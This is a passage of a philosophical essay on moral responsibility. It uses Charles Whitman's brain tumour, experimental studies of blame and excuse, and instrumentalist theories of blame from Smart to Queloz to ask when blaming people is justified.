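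Later experts have not settled the matter. Michael Koenigs, who studies brain lesions, told The Daily Texan that the tumour probably did not set off a psychotic rage but could have made Whitman a bit more aggressive or less empathetic. N. Bradley Keele, who studies the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear and aggression, suspected that the tumour was little more than "circumstantial". Whitman's biographer, Gary Lavergne, has met two doctors who doubt that he had a tumour at all. The brain is reportedly missing, so nobody can check. *Forensic neuropathology* (2026), a review of recent research, reports that most experts involved in the case thought nobody could establish a link between the tumour and the killings.

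Brain damage can make people aggressive. *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression* (Miller, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collected 61 published cases in which aggression appeared after localised brain damage. In 47 of them, most of the damage was in areas whose activity normally rises and falls with that of a network that includes the amygdala. This makes it more plausible that Whitman's tumour mattered. But the study included only people who had become aggressive, so it can't show how many people with similar damage never hurt anyone.

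*From Neuroscience to Law* describes a clearer case than Whitman's, because the man's behaviour could be compared with and without the tumour. A 40-year-old man with no known history of sexual interest in children began making advances to his young stepdaughter. After surgeons removed a tumour from the front of his brain and he completed a treatment programme, he was able to go home. A year later he was secretly collecting pornography again, and a scan showed that the tumour had regrown.

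Whitman's actions are the best evidence of his self-control. He waited four months after describing the plan to Heatly, and he put the letter aside when friends arrived. The tumour may have strengthened his impulses, but there is little sign that it took away his ability to plan, wait or hide his intentions.

### The doctor who had no choice

Whitman meant to kill, so lack of intent can't excuse him. Martin and Cushman (2016) open *Why we forgive what can't be controlled* with his case and suggest that people may forgive him because they feel that his diseased brain, rather than Whitman himself, caused the deaths. To test whether control matters apart from intention, they wrote stories about people who did the right thing and caused harm anyway.

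In one story, a doctor can give a patient with hearing problems one of two treatments, one with a 66% chance of a cure and the other with a 33% chance. If the patient does not recover, the doctor can publish a prestigious paper, and so has a selfish reason to pick the worse treatment. In one version, the doctor picks the better treatment anyway. In another, the patient is allergic to the worse one, so the doctor has to use the better one. Either way, the treatment fails. Americans recruited online rated the doctor, and the main characters of three similar stories, on scales from one to nine.

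| What people rated | Chose the better option | Had no alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment deserved | 2.93 | 2.43 |
| Control over the outcome | 4.72 | 2.96 |
| Causing the harm | 3.64 | 2.93 |
| Intending the harm | 2.31 | 2.10 |
| Bad moral character | 3.23 | 3.99 |

These averages come from three experiments, with 731, 1,517 and 857 people. People wanted to punish the doctor more for freely doing the right thing, although they also thought better of that doctor's character. The difference in how much they thought the doctor intended harm could be due to chance. When another 401 people could also answer that the doctor had meant to do good, they gave the doctor who had a choice more credit for good intentions. So intention can't explain the extra punishment, but a stronger sense that the doctor caused the harm might.

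Control also affects judgments of intention. When someone took the worse option and no harm followed, people's average punishment rating was 3.26 if the person had a choice and 1.69 if the person had no alternative.

Readers might have punished the doctor who had a choice because the other treatment could have worked. Martin and Cushman therefore ran a version with 1,636 people in which the alternative was a placebo that could not have cured the patient. The gap in punishment shrank to 0.3 points but did not disappear.

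They argue that the results count against treating moral luck as hindsight bias. If the failure had made the doctor's choice look reckless, people should have thought worse of the doctor's character too. This is a good argument, but the effects were small, and the average rating was close to "no punishment at all" in every version.

The experiments also differ from Whitman's case because they took away an option, while Whitman had plenty, including staying at home. People suspect that the tumour determined which one he chose. Martin and Cushman avoided stories about brain damage because these would give readers another cause to blame, but having one may be the main reason people excuse Whitman.

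### What an excuse marks

Martin and Cushman explain these results, like those of the dice game, by what people can learn from punishment. On this sanction account, excuses apply to conduct that sanctions cannot change.

The account has trouble explaining the placebo story, because a doctor who turns down a placebo for a real treatment, like a roller who picked the fair die, has nothing to learn from punishment. Martin and Cushman could again reply that people follow a heuristic, here assuming that anyone who had a choice can learn to choose better.

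Whether Whitman counts as responsible on this account depends on how one describes what he did. He was ready to die, so the threat of prison meant nothing to him. But that is true of any killer who expects to die, and people don't excuse all of them. Perhaps the test should be whether sanctions can change that kind of conduct. Planned murder probably responds to sanctions to some degree, but violence caused by a tumour may not, and Whitman's acts could be both.

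In *A Unified Empirical Account of Responsibility Judgments*, Björnsson and Persson argue that people hold someone responsible for an event if that person's motives are a significant part of the explanation for it. "Motives" includes values, habits and what a person fails to notice or care about. Motives of that kind must also tend to lead to such events and to respond to blame or praise, and the matter must be morally important. On this explanation account, when people excuse conduct, it is usually because the agent's own motives do not significantly explain it.

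Which cause counts as significant depends on what people take for granted. If lightning strikes a house and it burns down, people say the lightning caused the fire, although the fire also needed oxygen and wood. A fire engineer asking why this house burned when others survived lightning would point to something in its construction.

In *The Explanatory Component of Moral Responsibility*, Björnsson and Persson apply this to everyday excuses. If a bank clerk hands over money because robbers threaten to dump rotten vegetables on the clerk's car, the clerk seems responsible for the loss, but not if the robbers threaten to kill people. Almost anyone would give in to a death threat, so the clerk's motives explain very little. Likewise, a driver who crashes because a brain haemorrhage has slowed her reflexes is not to blame.

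Björnsson and Persson tested the account with fifteen short stories. In one, Kevin sees a dog in a hot car, decides it is none of his business and goes shopping, and the dog passes out. People rated how responsible Kevin was and whether the dog passed out because he didn't care enough about it. Across all the stories, the two ratings correlated at 0.71. This fits the account but does not show which judgment comes first, since anyone who already blames Kevin will readily agree that he didn't care.

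An experiment by Robert Woolfolk and colleagues is a harder test. In its story, terrorists give a man named Bill a drug that makes him obey any order, then order him to shoot his friend. People held Bill more responsible if he was glad of the chance than if he did not want to do it (3.25 versus 2.25 on a seven-point scale), although the drug is supposed to explain the shooting in both cases. Björnsson and Persson reply that both ratings are low, and that some people may not have believed the drug left Bill no choice. The reply is reasonable, but the result also suggests that people blame someone partly for welcoming an act. It is hard to say whether Whitman welcomed his, because he complained about his violent thoughts but also gave reasons for acting on them.

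The explanation account does show why people can agree on the facts about Whitman and still disagree about blame. People who compare him with other young men who had violent fathers and never killed anyone will notice the tumour, while those who compare him with other tumour patients who never killed anyone will notice his hatred and his planning. A tumour can also lead to violence by changing a person's motives. If it made Whitman care less about strangers, his indifference explains the shootings and the tumour explains his indifference, and people may stop explaining at his indifference or continue to the tumour.

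The two accounts may be compatible. Björnsson and Persson think that the need to influence one another shaped the idea of responsibility, but that people who use the idea don't consider whether blame would work in a particular case. They will blame a reckless driver who died in the crash, for example. If that is right, the function of responsibility judgments is to change behaviour, but people make them by looking at what explains the act. People would then be using a heuristic when they excuse someone, and we should expect errors wherever a person's motives explain an act but blame can't change those motives.

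### From one brain to every brain

In *For the Law, Neuroscience Changes Nothing and Everything* (2004), Joshua Greene and Jonathan Cohen argue that as scientists learn more about the brain, ordinary criminals will come to seem as much the victims of circumstance as someone with a tumour. They imagine scientists who design a man they call Mr Puppet. The scientists choose his genes and script his upbringing, down to how his relatives and teachers treat him, so that he will become a criminal. He grows up and kills someone during a drug deal. Mr Puppet is sane and knows what he is doing, but Greene and Cohen expect us to see him as a pawn. Their argument goes roughly like this:

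1. Mr Puppet does not deserve to suffer for the killing, because forces beyond his control made him the kind of man who would do it.
2. Forces beyond their control also made ordinary criminals what they are, and it makes no difference to desert that nobody planned those forces.
3. So ordinary criminals do not deserve to suffer either.
4. Punishment therefore needs some other justification, such as preventing crime.

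The first premise depends on our reaction to the story, and the explanation account can explain that reaction. The scientists' plan is so striking that we pay less attention to Mr Puppet's own greed or callousness. Experiments show how much such shifts of attention matter. Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe described a universe in which earlier events completely cause everything that happens. When asked whether anyone there could be fully morally responsible, 86% of people said no. But when asked about a man in that universe who kills his wife and children because he is attracted to his secretary, 72% said he was fully responsible.

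In another experiment, Eddy Nahmias and colleagues told some people that thoughts, desires and plans completely cause our decisions, and told others that chemical reactions in the brain do. In the first group, 89% agreed that people should still be held responsible, compared with 41% in the second. Both descriptions were deterministic, so determinism alone can't account for the difference. People seem to withdraw blame when an explanation leaves out a person's reasons, as also happens when they hear about Whitman's tumour.

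Björnsson and Persson think this kind of evidence favours everyday judgments over those that sceptical arguments produce. A sceptic can answer that everyday judgments leave out most of an act's causes, and that people usually judge better when they know more. The experiments show that what people attend to changes how they judge an act, but they don't establish which way of looking at it is right.

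The second premise is less secure. Martin and Cushman describe an experiment by Phillips and Shaw in which people blamed a man less if someone had manipulated him intentionally rather than unintentionally. So Mr Puppet may seem innocent partly because there is someone else to blame. Greene and Cohen could say that on reflection the manipulator's intent should make no difference, since Mr Puppet has no more control over his upbringing in one case than in the other. But then they would be trusting our reaction to Mr Puppet while dismissing our reaction to his designers. They would be safer dropping the story and relying on the Consequence Argument, which doesn't need a designer.

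Compatibilists would object that a cause is not automatically an excuse. Healthy brains have causes too, and they allow people to weigh reasons and resist impulses. A tumour excuses someone if it destroys that ability, so compatibilists need to know how much of it Whitman still had in August 1966.

Even if the first three steps are sound, the fourth only identifies a possible replacement for desert. Strawson, for one, thought that good effects were the wrong sort of reason for blaming people.

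### Desert as a useful illusion

If nobody deserves to suffer, it is odd that so many people are sure that wrongdoers do. The philosopher Tamler Sommers offers an evolutionary explanation in *The Illusion of Freedom Evolves* (2007). As a debunking argument, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection favoured feelings such as anger because they made people punish cheats even at a cost to themselves.
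2. It also favoured the belief that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, because people might otherwise have reasoned their way out of costly punishment.
3. So people would believe in desert whether or not anyone deserved anything.
4. If people would hold a belief whether or not it was true, the fact that it seems obvious to them is no evidence for it.
5. Unless there is other evidence for desert, people have no good reason to believe in it.

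The goat example shows how the first premise could be true, and some men did pay to punish cheats who would never find out. But many players in the experiments never punished anyone, and most victims chose not to punish when they could have equal compensation instead. So even if selection favoured anger, it did not make costly punishment irresistible.

If the second premise is right, people probably believe more strongly in free will when they want to punish someone, and behave differently when their belief in it weakens. Psychologists have tested both predictions.

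Clark and colleagues (2014), in *Free to Punish*, found that people expressed more belief in free will after reading about an immoral act than after reading about a neutral one. Students also expressed more belief in free will after hearing that a classmate had cheated. The wish to punish seemed to explain the increase. But Monroe and Ysidron (2021) tried three times to replicate the findings and found no consistent rise in general belief in free will. People did think an immoral person had acted more freely than someone whose act was neutral, but in a further experiment they thought the same of people whose acts were unusually good or just strange. This fits the explanation account, since people look for a motive when someone does something unexpected.

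Clark, Winegard and Shariff (2021) replied with 14 new studies, involving 4,014 people, and combined the available results. Across these studies, reading about wrongdoing had a correlation of 0.25 with thinking that the wrongdoer had free will and 0.13 with belief in free will in general, so it accounted for less than 2% of the differences between people in that general belief. When the comparison story was also about bad behaviour, both correlations were about 0.05. The wish to punish probably strengthens belief in free will, but only slightly.

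The evidence that weaker belief in free will changes behaviour is even poorer. In 2008, Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler reported that students cheated more after reading a passage that denied free will, but later attempts to replicate this failed. Genschow and colleagues (2023) combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. Arguments against free will weakened belief in it by 0.29 standard deviations, so someone who had read one had about a 58% chance of believing in free will less than someone who hadn't. After adjusting for small samples and for the tendency to publish positive results, the researchers found little evidence that weakening belief affected anything else.

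This is some evidence against both the second premise and the fear that people would behave badly if they stopped believing in free will. The evidence is weak for both because a short text barely changes a lifelong belief. People may also stop believing in free will and still feel that wrongdoers deserve to suffer.

Whether the third premise is true depends on the function of blame. If blame exists to change how partners behave, people who could not tell a seizure from an attack would waste their effort. If it exists to help people choose partners, they need to recognise real intentions. Both functions require people to track real differences in control, so they would not make the same judgments whatever the facts. DeScioli's side-taking hypothesis is more favourable to the sceptic, because it only requires onlookers to agree on whom to oppose.

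This reply gives us some reason to trust people's judgment about whether Whitman could control himself, but defenders of desert also need a reason to think that he deserved to suffer if he could, and the reply doesn't provide one. Anger at people who can control themselves would have been just as useful even if nobody deserved anything.

The fourth premise may undermine more than belief in desert. Natural selection probably also helped to produce the beliefs that parents should look after their children and that suffering is bad. If the usefulness of belief in desert undermines it, the same argument may undermine these beliefs. It may even undermine the belief that it is unfair to make people suffer for what they could not control, which leads many sceptics to want to abandon retribution.

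A sceptic could accept this conclusion about all of morality, or argue that desert has a special problem because it conflicts with determinism. The second option is more plausible, but then the argument against desert is determinism, and evolution only explains why so many people make the mistake. Either way, the debunking argument could show only that belief in desert lacks support, and a sceptic who calls desert an illusion also has to show that the belief is false.

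### Blame that fits and blame that should change

Strawson thought that no such argument could make people give up resentment and gratitude, because their commitment to ordinary human relationships is "too thoroughgoing and deeply rooted" for a general theory to dislodge. But even if people can't stop blaming one another, it doesn't follow that blame is justified.

In *Compatibilism and Truly Minimal Morality*, Quigley (2024) tries to fill this gap with an argument from the political philosopher Gerald Gaus. Like Boyd and Gintis, Gaus thinks that groups did better if some of their members punished rule-breakers even when doing so did not benefit them. In Gaus's account, the reactive attitudes motivated those members to punish. If cooperative society needs these attitudes, people have a very strong reason to keep them.

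That reason supports only as much blame as cooperation requires. Quigley calls evolution "a blunt tool" and thinks we may have evolved to be far more punitive than necessary. Sceptics about desert can therefore argue for gentler practices without asking anyone to give up blame altogether.

Quigley borrows a comparison with humour from the philosopher David Shoemaker to explain how blame can be fitting and still need reform. If everyone in a group finds a cruel joke funny, telling them "that's not funny" is a mistake, because their sense of humour determines what is funny. But "that shouldn't be funny" can be right, and people do stop laughing at some jokes once they see them as cruel. Quigley thinks it is likewise a mistake to say that, because determinism is true, criminals "aren't really responsible". Someone who says this is like a baseball player who claims he isn't out after three strikes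 because the rules ought to allow four. But it can be right to say that criminals "shouldn't be responsible", and if people change their practice of holding one another responsible, they change who is responsible.

On this view, existing practice excuses Whitman if the tumour took away his control, and there is little evidence that it did. Whether people should change that practice to excuse more killers with damaged brains or violent childhoods is a separate question. Quigley suggests extending excuses gradually and seeing whether cooperation survives, but people would also need a way to deal with those who are dangerous but not to blame.

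One weakness of the comparison with humour is that Quigley can't say a whole group is mistaken about who is responsible. If a group blamed toddlers exactly as it blames adults, Quigley would have to say that the toddlers are responsible but shouldn't be. It seems more natural to say that the group is wrong about the toddlers, who lack abilities that blame presupposes.

Quigley also says that once people have made every justified reform, there is "nowhere for this injustice to reside", even if some people still suffer for things they could not ultimately control. A sceptic need not accept this, because a prisoner who suffers so that others can cooperate may have a complaint even if no better practice is possible, just as someone may have a complaint about losing a home to a road that the town needs.

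Quigley worries that people who see blame as a tool for cooperation may stop feeling it, and that cooperation would then suffer. But comedians know they are working for money and still try to be funny, and athletes who say their job is to entertain still try to win. The experiments on free will are also mildly reassuring, since people who read that free will does not exist seem to go on much as before.

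It is harder to say how much blame cooperation needs. Enga magistrates settled hundreds of disputes without recommending jail, and the Mentawai resolve most wrongs without punishment by outsiders. These examples suggest that many societies could punish much less than they do. They provide less evidence about whether cooperation needs resentment, because the victims in both places were often angry, and their anger may have been part of why offenders paid compensation.

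## Justifying blame by its effects: Smart's lazy pupil

In 1961 the philosopher J. J. C. Smart described two schoolboys who don't do their homework. Tommy isn't clever enough to do it, and no threat, promise or punishment will make him more likely to do it next time. The other boy is lazy, and threats do work on him. Smart thought this gave the schoolmaster good reason to reproach the lazy boy and none to reproach Tommy.

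In *Instrumentalism about Moral Responsibility Revisited*, Jefferson (2019) quotes Smart's passage about the lazy pupil. Smart concedes that the boy's environment may completely determine whether he does his homework, but adds that "one part of the environment is the threatening schoolmaster". Determinism is therefore no reason to stop reproaching the boy. Quigley defended blame by arguing that cooperation needs it. Smart goes further and thinks the effects of praise and blame settle who is responsible.

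### Where pressure works

Schlick had argued much the same in 1930. In *P. F. Strawson's Consequentialism*, McGeer calls this the "moral pressure" view and contrasts it with the view that people must earn praise and blame by what they do.

| Question | Moral pressure view | Desert view |
|---|---|---|
| Why praise or blame anyone? | To steer how people behave in future | Because of what they did, whether or not it does any good |
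| What must the person be like? | Able to decide rationally, and free from coercion, delusion and compulsion | The ultimate source of the act |
| Would determinism be a problem? | No, since praise and blame work by causing people to change | Yes |

The pressure view explains many ordinary excuses well, because we mostly excuse people when blaming them would do no good. Scolding someone who has had a seizure won't prevent the next one, and reproaching a bank clerk who gave in to a death threat is unlikely to change what clerks do when someone threatens to kill them.

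But Smart's two boys also differ in ability, since only one of them can do the homework. Imagine a third boy who could do it easily but is so stubborn that no reproach has ever moved him. On Smart's account he is no more responsible than Tommy, but most people would probably blame him at least as much as the lazy boy.

Brink and Nelkin (2024), in *The Nature and Significance of Blame*, offer a test that correctly counts the stubborn boy as blameworthy. They think a person is blameworthy for a wrong if they had a fair opportunity to avoid it and didn't take it. A fair opportunity requires some ability to understand and follow norms, and circumstances that allow it. The lazy boy and the stubborn boy had that opportunity and Tommy did not, and we can say so without knowing how any of them reacts to a scolding. It also seems more natural to explain why reproach works on the lazy boy by his ability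 to do his homework than the other way around.

This is a serious problem if Smart's account is meant to define responsibility, but a smaller one if it is meant to explain why people have the category. It is usually easier for a master to tell whether a boy can do sums than to predict how a scolding will affect him. If people judge responsibility by a quick rule, ability is a good cue, and the stubborn boy is the sort of case where the rule would fail.

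Smart's master also knows which boy was lazy and which couldn't do the work, while a real master may see only an empty exercise book. Suppose a reproach does 2 units of good to a lazy boy, but 5 units of harm to a boy who couldn't do the work, because he now gives up trying. The master should then reproach a boy only if he is more than 71% sure that the boy was lazy. Even if he cares only about effects, he would usually do better to ask why the homework is missing and listen to the boy's excuse, since this takes a moment and may settle the matter.

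### Dogs, the dead and a scapegoat

Dogs and infants also change their behaviour in response to rewards and punishments, but nobody thinks a dog is morally responsible for chewing a shoe. If responsibility depended only on how easily someone can be influenced, children would be more responsible than adults. Conversely, people go on blaming tyrants for centuries after their deaths, even though nobody can influence the dead.

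A third objection is that it might be useful to blame someone who did nothing wrong, or who couldn't help it. The master could reproach Tommy in front of the class to frighten the others into working. Jefferson points out that Smart doesn't consider this, because he separates whether Tommy is responsible from whether treating him as if he were would help others. But as a utilitarian, Smart had no obvious reason to object to such blame if the benefits were large enough.

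Strawson objected that the usefulness of practices such as blame in regulating behaviour "is not even the right sort of basis" for them as we understand them. Suppose the homework was half of a joint project, and the lazy boy's partner had to stay up late doing both halves. If he asks why she resents him, she can answer that he left her to do all of it. Even if her resentment will make him more reliable, that doesn't answer his question. Similarly, offering someone ten dollars to find a joke funny gives them a reason to laugh but doesn't make the joke any funnier.

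McGeer also sees an incoherence in Schlick and Smart's view. They say that blame is suitable only for people who can make rational decisions, but they recommend managing those people with rewards and punishments, which ignores that ability.

But Strawson also thought effects could matter, writing that we may have good reason to drop or change some of these practices if we discover that they don't work as we thought. The two remarks are compatible, because the effects of resentment can be a reason to keep or give up the practice without being anyone's reason for resenting the lazy boy. Most later instrumentalists rely on this distinction. McGeer reads Strawson as a sophisticated kind of *consequentialist*, someone who judges things by their consequences, but admits that this is a minority view.

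### Judging the practice, not each reproach

In *Building Better Beings* (2013), Vargas argues that responsibility practices are justified if, over time and on balance, they make people better at recognising moral considerations and acting on them. A single act of blame doesn't have to improve anyone.

This could matter in a larger class. Suppose that, of twenty lazy boys, fourteen would reform if reproached and six would only sulk. Each reproach causes 1 unit of distress and does 3 units of good if the boy reforms.

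| The master's policy | Boys he reproaches | Boys who reform | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproach all twenty | 20 | 14 | 22 |
| Excuse the six who sulk | 14 | 14 | 28 |
| Excuse sulkers, after four more boys learn to sulk | 10 | 10 | 20 |

A master who considers each boy separately, as Smart recommends, will excuse the six. But once other boys notice that sulking gets a boy out of trouble, the class may end up worse off than if he had reproached everyone. Vargas makes a similar point about indignation and gratitude. These feelings sometimes influence no one, but the whole system keeps working partly because people commonly feel them.

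Anyone who justifies rules by their results still faces a familiar difficulty. If one boy always sulks when reproached, and nobody would find out that the master had let him off, letting him off does more good than reproaching him. Vargas could reply that allowing secret exceptions would change the practice, probably for the worse, since masters would often misjudge when an exception was safe. That is a good reason for the master not to make a habit of secret exceptions, but it isn't clearly a reason to reproach this boy today.

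Vargas also gives up Smart's definition of a responsible agent. For Vargas, the effects of the practice justify it, but a separate list of capacities determines who is responsible. The stubborn boy can therefore be responsible even though no reproach will change him.

According to Jefferson, McGeer worries that even with this separation, if the practice worked better when people also blamed some of those who lack the capacities, its effects would seem to justify blaming people who aren't responsible. Tommy could then still be made a scapegoat.

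### Expectations that build abilities

In *Scaffolding Agency*, McGeer (2018) tries to close the gap by changing the account of what a responsible agent is. She first considers two simpler possibilities.

Being responsible might be like being fashionable. White knee-socks have real features, but only current norms can make those features fashionable, and the people who set the fashion can't all be wrong about it. Quigley's problem with a group that blames toddlers comes from a view like this. Responsibility might instead be like redness. People notice red things because of the kind of eyes they have, but the surfaces would have the same properties if nobody could see them, and everyone could misjudge a colour under strange lighting.

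McGeer thinks neither picture adequately answers people who want blame to be deserved, and proposes the "scaffolding view". On this view, the capacities of a responsible agent are real, but they are like skills, and other people's reactive attitudes help to develop and maintain them. Jefferson reports a related argument by McGeer and Philip Pettit that people become better at responding to moral reasons partly by imagining how others will react and whether they could justify themselves.

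On this view, the project partner finds out whether the lazy boy can be considerate, but she also treats him as someone who can. If he takes her complaint seriously, he gets some practice at being considerate. This answers Strawson better than Smart can, since she addresses her complaint to the boy's understanding. The stubborn boy is harder to classify, because other people's expectations may have given him an ability that he refuses to use, or may have failed to give it to him.

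*A Challenge for the Scaffolding View of Responsibility* objects that the view redefines sensitivity to moral reasons to fit existing practices. One boy might do his half of a joint project because he dreads his partner's reaction, and another because leaving it to her would be unfair. The second boy is sensitive to the moral reason itself. The paper argues that the scaffolding view overlooks this "genuine" sensitivity, and that it would be better to admit that people can be responsible agents without having much of it.

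The distinction is real but often hard to apply. The first boy may dread his partner's reaction because he knows her complaint would be fair. No one could tell whether the dread or the fairness moved him unless he were sure he would never have to face her.

Other people's expectations can also make someone worse. Jefferson, Heinrichs and Sifferd examine how the social environment undermines moral agency in street gangs and in online communities of "incels", men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate. A boy whose classmates jeer at anyone who works hard is responding to expectations too. An instrumentalist who wants to justify blame therefore has to show that the expectations behind it are good, not just that they are effective.

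### Partly responsible

Jefferson agrees with Vargas that the practice of holding people responsible needs justifying as a whole, but she ties being responsible more closely to that practice than he does. On her account, a responsible agent is someone whose moral agency can develop or be maintained through being held responsible. By moral agency she means understanding moral reasons and being willing to act on them, so behaving better after a scolding isn't enough to make someone a responsible agent.

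This excludes dogs, since nobody expects a dog to understand why chewing a shoe was wrong, and it excludes infants for the same reason. When a one-year-old hits someone, Jefferson would take the child's hand away and say "no", without blaming the child.

An older child can begin to understand. In Jefferson's example, little Jane kicks little Jimmy. An adult tells her off, asks how she would feel if someone kicked her, and perhaps takes away her half hour of computer games. Jane is less blameworthy than an adult who kicked Jimmy would be, and adults usually explain more and punish less with her. Sometimes they only act annoyed, to show her that the kick matters. Jefferson concludes that the adults hold a partly responsible person partly responsible.

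She has to explain why Jane is less responsible than an adult, even though Jane is easier to influence. She answers that how responsible someone is depends on how well they can understand and act on moral reasons. This is sensible, but it brings her view much closer to Vargas's. If that capacity determines how responsible Jane is, it is less clear what Jane's openness to influence adds.

The two tests could give different answers for a very wise person who occasionally does wrong but has nothing left to learn. Jefferson doubts that such a person exists, because anyone who commits an avoidable wrong still has some wisdom or self-control to gain. She is probably right about real people. But if the two tests always give the same answer in practice, we can't use ordinary cases to determine which of them defines responsibility.

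Brandenburg, in *Consequentialism and the Responsibility of Children*, criticises accounts of this kind for assigning much the same purpose to blaming children and blaming adults. The joint project shows why this might be a mistake. When a teacher tells the lazy boy off, improving him is obviously part of the job. His project partner isn't bringing him up and may just want him to acknowledge that he let her down.

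In the 2019 paper, Jefferson says that the dead are, strictly speaking, no longer blameworthy, although they were when alive. People can still condemn what the dead did, and this gives the living a reason to behave well if they care how others will remember them. In *Blaming the dead*, however, Jefferson argues that people can sensibly and justifiably blame the dead, though not in every case.

She gives two replies about the scapegoat. One is that people have a right not to be blamed for what they aren't responsible for, and no benefit to others can outweigh that right. The other is that blaming such people doesn't improve anyone's moral agency. Her example is a severely autistic teenager who can't speak and attacks his family under stress. His family may need to restrain him, but if they treated him as fully to blame, they would misunderstand what he is capable of.

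The second reply works well if the class knows that Tommy tried. The other boys would learn that trying doesn't protect them, much as players in Alam and Rai's experiments were more willing to share once the rules protected those who shared. But if the class thinks Tommy is lazy, reproaching him could teach them a good lesson about effort. In that case only the right protects him, and Jefferson doesn't derive it from effects. She points out that one can be an instrumentalist about responsibility without being a consequentialist about everything. That is a fair answer, but it means we can't determine whom we may blame from effects alone.

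Jefferson replies to Strawson that we judge an act by looking back at what someone did and why, and decide how to react by considering effects. People don't need to have the effects in mind when they react, and may do more good if they don't. She also accepts that if our present ways of blaming people don't make them more responsive to moral reasons, we should give them up where we can.

### Bringing someone to see what they did

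Suppose the lazy boy's partner reproaches him by telling him how late she stayed up. He is sorry and sees that he treated her badly, but his homework doesn't improve. Smart would count the reproach as a failure, but Fricker (2016), in *What's the Point of Blame?*, would count it as a success, because she thinks the point of blame is to bring the moral understanding of the wrongdoer and the blamer closer together. She takes "Communicative Blame", in which one person tells another what they did wrong, as the basic kind and tries to understand other kinds through it.

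*Minimalist Blame* (Fricker, 2025), a lecture that develops the idea, takes its main example from Jane Austen's *Emma*. At a picnic, Emma makes a cruel joke about Miss Bates, a talkative old friend of her family. Mr Knightley asks how she could be so unfeeling. Emma blushes but tries to laugh it off, saying that Miss Bates probably didn't understand. Knightley tells her that Miss Bates understood perfectly. He agrees that Miss Bates can be ridiculous, but reminds Emma that she is poor and has known Emma since infancy. By the end, Emma can't believe she was so brutal.

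Knightley's motives are mixed, since he is falling in love with Emma and her flirting with another man has annoyed him. Fricker thinks his reproach achieves its purpose anyway. She also stresses that the reproach is a conversation. People who have been wronged can exaggerate, so they need to be open to what the other person says.

Fricker makes clear in the lecture that she is recommending this kind of blame, not claiming that all blame is like it. Some people blame to take revenge, and she thinks we would do better without that. She defines blaming someone in this way as finding fault with them in an accusing spirit, which doesn't require anger. Someone who reads about corruption in a distant country, for example, can blame its king calmly.

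Fricker argues that Communicative Blame does no harm, so nobody needs to show that wrongdoers deserve harm before using it. Emma's remorse is painful, but it is just what it feels like to understand what she did. This is persuasive when the blamer is right and speaks in private. It is less persuasive when a master reproaches a boy in front of thirty others, because the boy then suffers humiliation as well as remorse. Fricker could reply that the master should speak to him alone. A mistaken reproach is a harder case for her, because a boy who feels remorse for something he didn't do suffers needlessly.

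Brink and Nelkin doubt that telling someone off is the basic kind of blame. People blame silently and from far away. Someone can blame their parents for years before realising it, but it would be odd to promise them something for years without realising it. Brink and Nelkin take the core of blame to be a negative attitude towards someone, based on the belief that the person is blameworthy. This attitude tends to lead to reproaches, protests and demands for an apology.

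### Blame that works only if it is sincere

The lazy boy would probably feel managed and learn little if his partner told him, "I'm only saying this to make you more reliable". Queloz (2020) builds an argument on this kind of failure in *The self-effacing functionality of blame*.

Queloz asks whether there could be a society in which people blamed one another only because it was useful. An irritated grunt would not be enough. A man who likes torturing kittens would learn from it that Tom dislikes this, and would wait until Tom had gone out. So the blamer has to tell him what is wrong with it. A blamer could do this hypocritically, caring nothing about kittens but thinking that things go better if other people do. Queloz thinks the real difficulty lies with the person blamed:

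1. Blame normally makes someone more responsive to a moral reason only if they come to think that the blame is justified. Otherwise it may frighten them or make them resentful, but it won't produce remorse.
2. They can't think it justified while caring nothing about the reason they ignored.
3. Once they do care about that reason, it justifies the blame in their eyes. Before then, the blame hasn't yet proved useful. Afterwards, they no longer need its usefulness to justify it.
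4. So blame can do its job only among people who think, at least some of the time, that something other than its usefulness justifies it.

Queloz concludes that the usefulness of blame explains why people blame one another for moral reasons, but does not justify their doing so. He calls the function of blame "self-effacing", because blame can serve that function only if people are guided by other reasons. This differs from a case where people have forgotten what a practice was for, as might happen if a religion took over an old custom and gave it a new meaning.

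The argument's first step is true of only some of the proposed functions of blame. Smart's master needs the lazy boy to fear him, but doesn't need the boy to agree with him. If anger is a costly signal to onlookers, it can work even when its target thinks it is outrageous. The argument is therefore strongest against McGeer and Jefferson, who want blame to make people more responsive to moral reasons.

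The third step shows that the boy will have a moral reason to accept the blame, but it doesn't rule out usefulness as a second one. Years later he might think both that he deserved the blame and that his partner did well to express it, because it made him more considerate. Similarly, promises are useful only because people keep them even when it is inconvenient, yet people can still defend the practice of promising by its usefulness.

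Queloz expects a reply like this and says that people can't keep holding both justifications. Someone who believes that blame is really justified by its usefulness will come to see the moral reasons as a useful pretence and stop taking them seriously, which Queloz calls the "alienation effect". He draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams, who remarked that this kind of justification best suits a situation where the people who understand it are not the people whose behaviour is being changed. That might be true of a schoolmaster and his pupils, but not of two friends.

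The philosopher Dale Miller argues that the danger is small, because reactive attitudes are too resilient for an occasional thought about consequences to weaken them. Queloz replies that if thinking about consequences can't weaken our attitudes, it can't improve them either, so there is little point in it. That may go too far, since people could learn, for example, to reproach children in private without feeling any less indignant.

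He also says the problem is philosophical and not merely psychological, because these thoughts would conflict in anyone who considered them carefully. But whether blame would stop working depends on what people would actually do. The experiments on free will slightly favour Miller, since people who had just read arguments against free will seem to have behaved much as before. People also seem able to hold different views of punishment without noticing, as when men who mostly gave deterrence as their reason for punishing also punished in secret.

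In *Working out how blame works*, Jefferson (2026) rejects Queloz's claim that the explanation of blame and its justification must be separate. She argues that a functional explanation could in principle support an instrumentalist justification by showing that blame has morally good effects. She doesn't think anyone has yet developed a functional account well enough to do this, and she adds that the function of blame need not be admirable.

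That last point also creates a difficulty for Queloz, who thinks that understanding the function of blame should strengthen our confidence in it. It should if the function is to help people respond to moral reasons. But if DeScioli is right that condemnation exists so that onlookers all take the same side, understanding its function is much less reassuring, because a shared but unjust rule would serve that purpose just as well.

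### Whether blaming children improves them

Children are the natural test case for these views, since adults often blame them openly to improve them. Brink and Nelkin mention discouraging research, which suggests that children learn and take in norms best without external rewards and punishments, and that blame itself may sometimes be unproductive. Parents and teachers might do better by setting an example or encouraging good behaviour. This evidence is limited, since Brink and Nelkin cite only two works, both by the education writer Alfie Kohn (1993 and 2006). They say that more research is needed and that some of the claims may confuse blame with punishment.

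That confusion would matter a great deal, because taking away Jane's computer games could fail where asking her how she would feel if someone kicked her works. Likewise, the toddler sent to time-out for biting may learn nothing because the punishment seems unfair, but that doesn't show that an explanation would have failed too.

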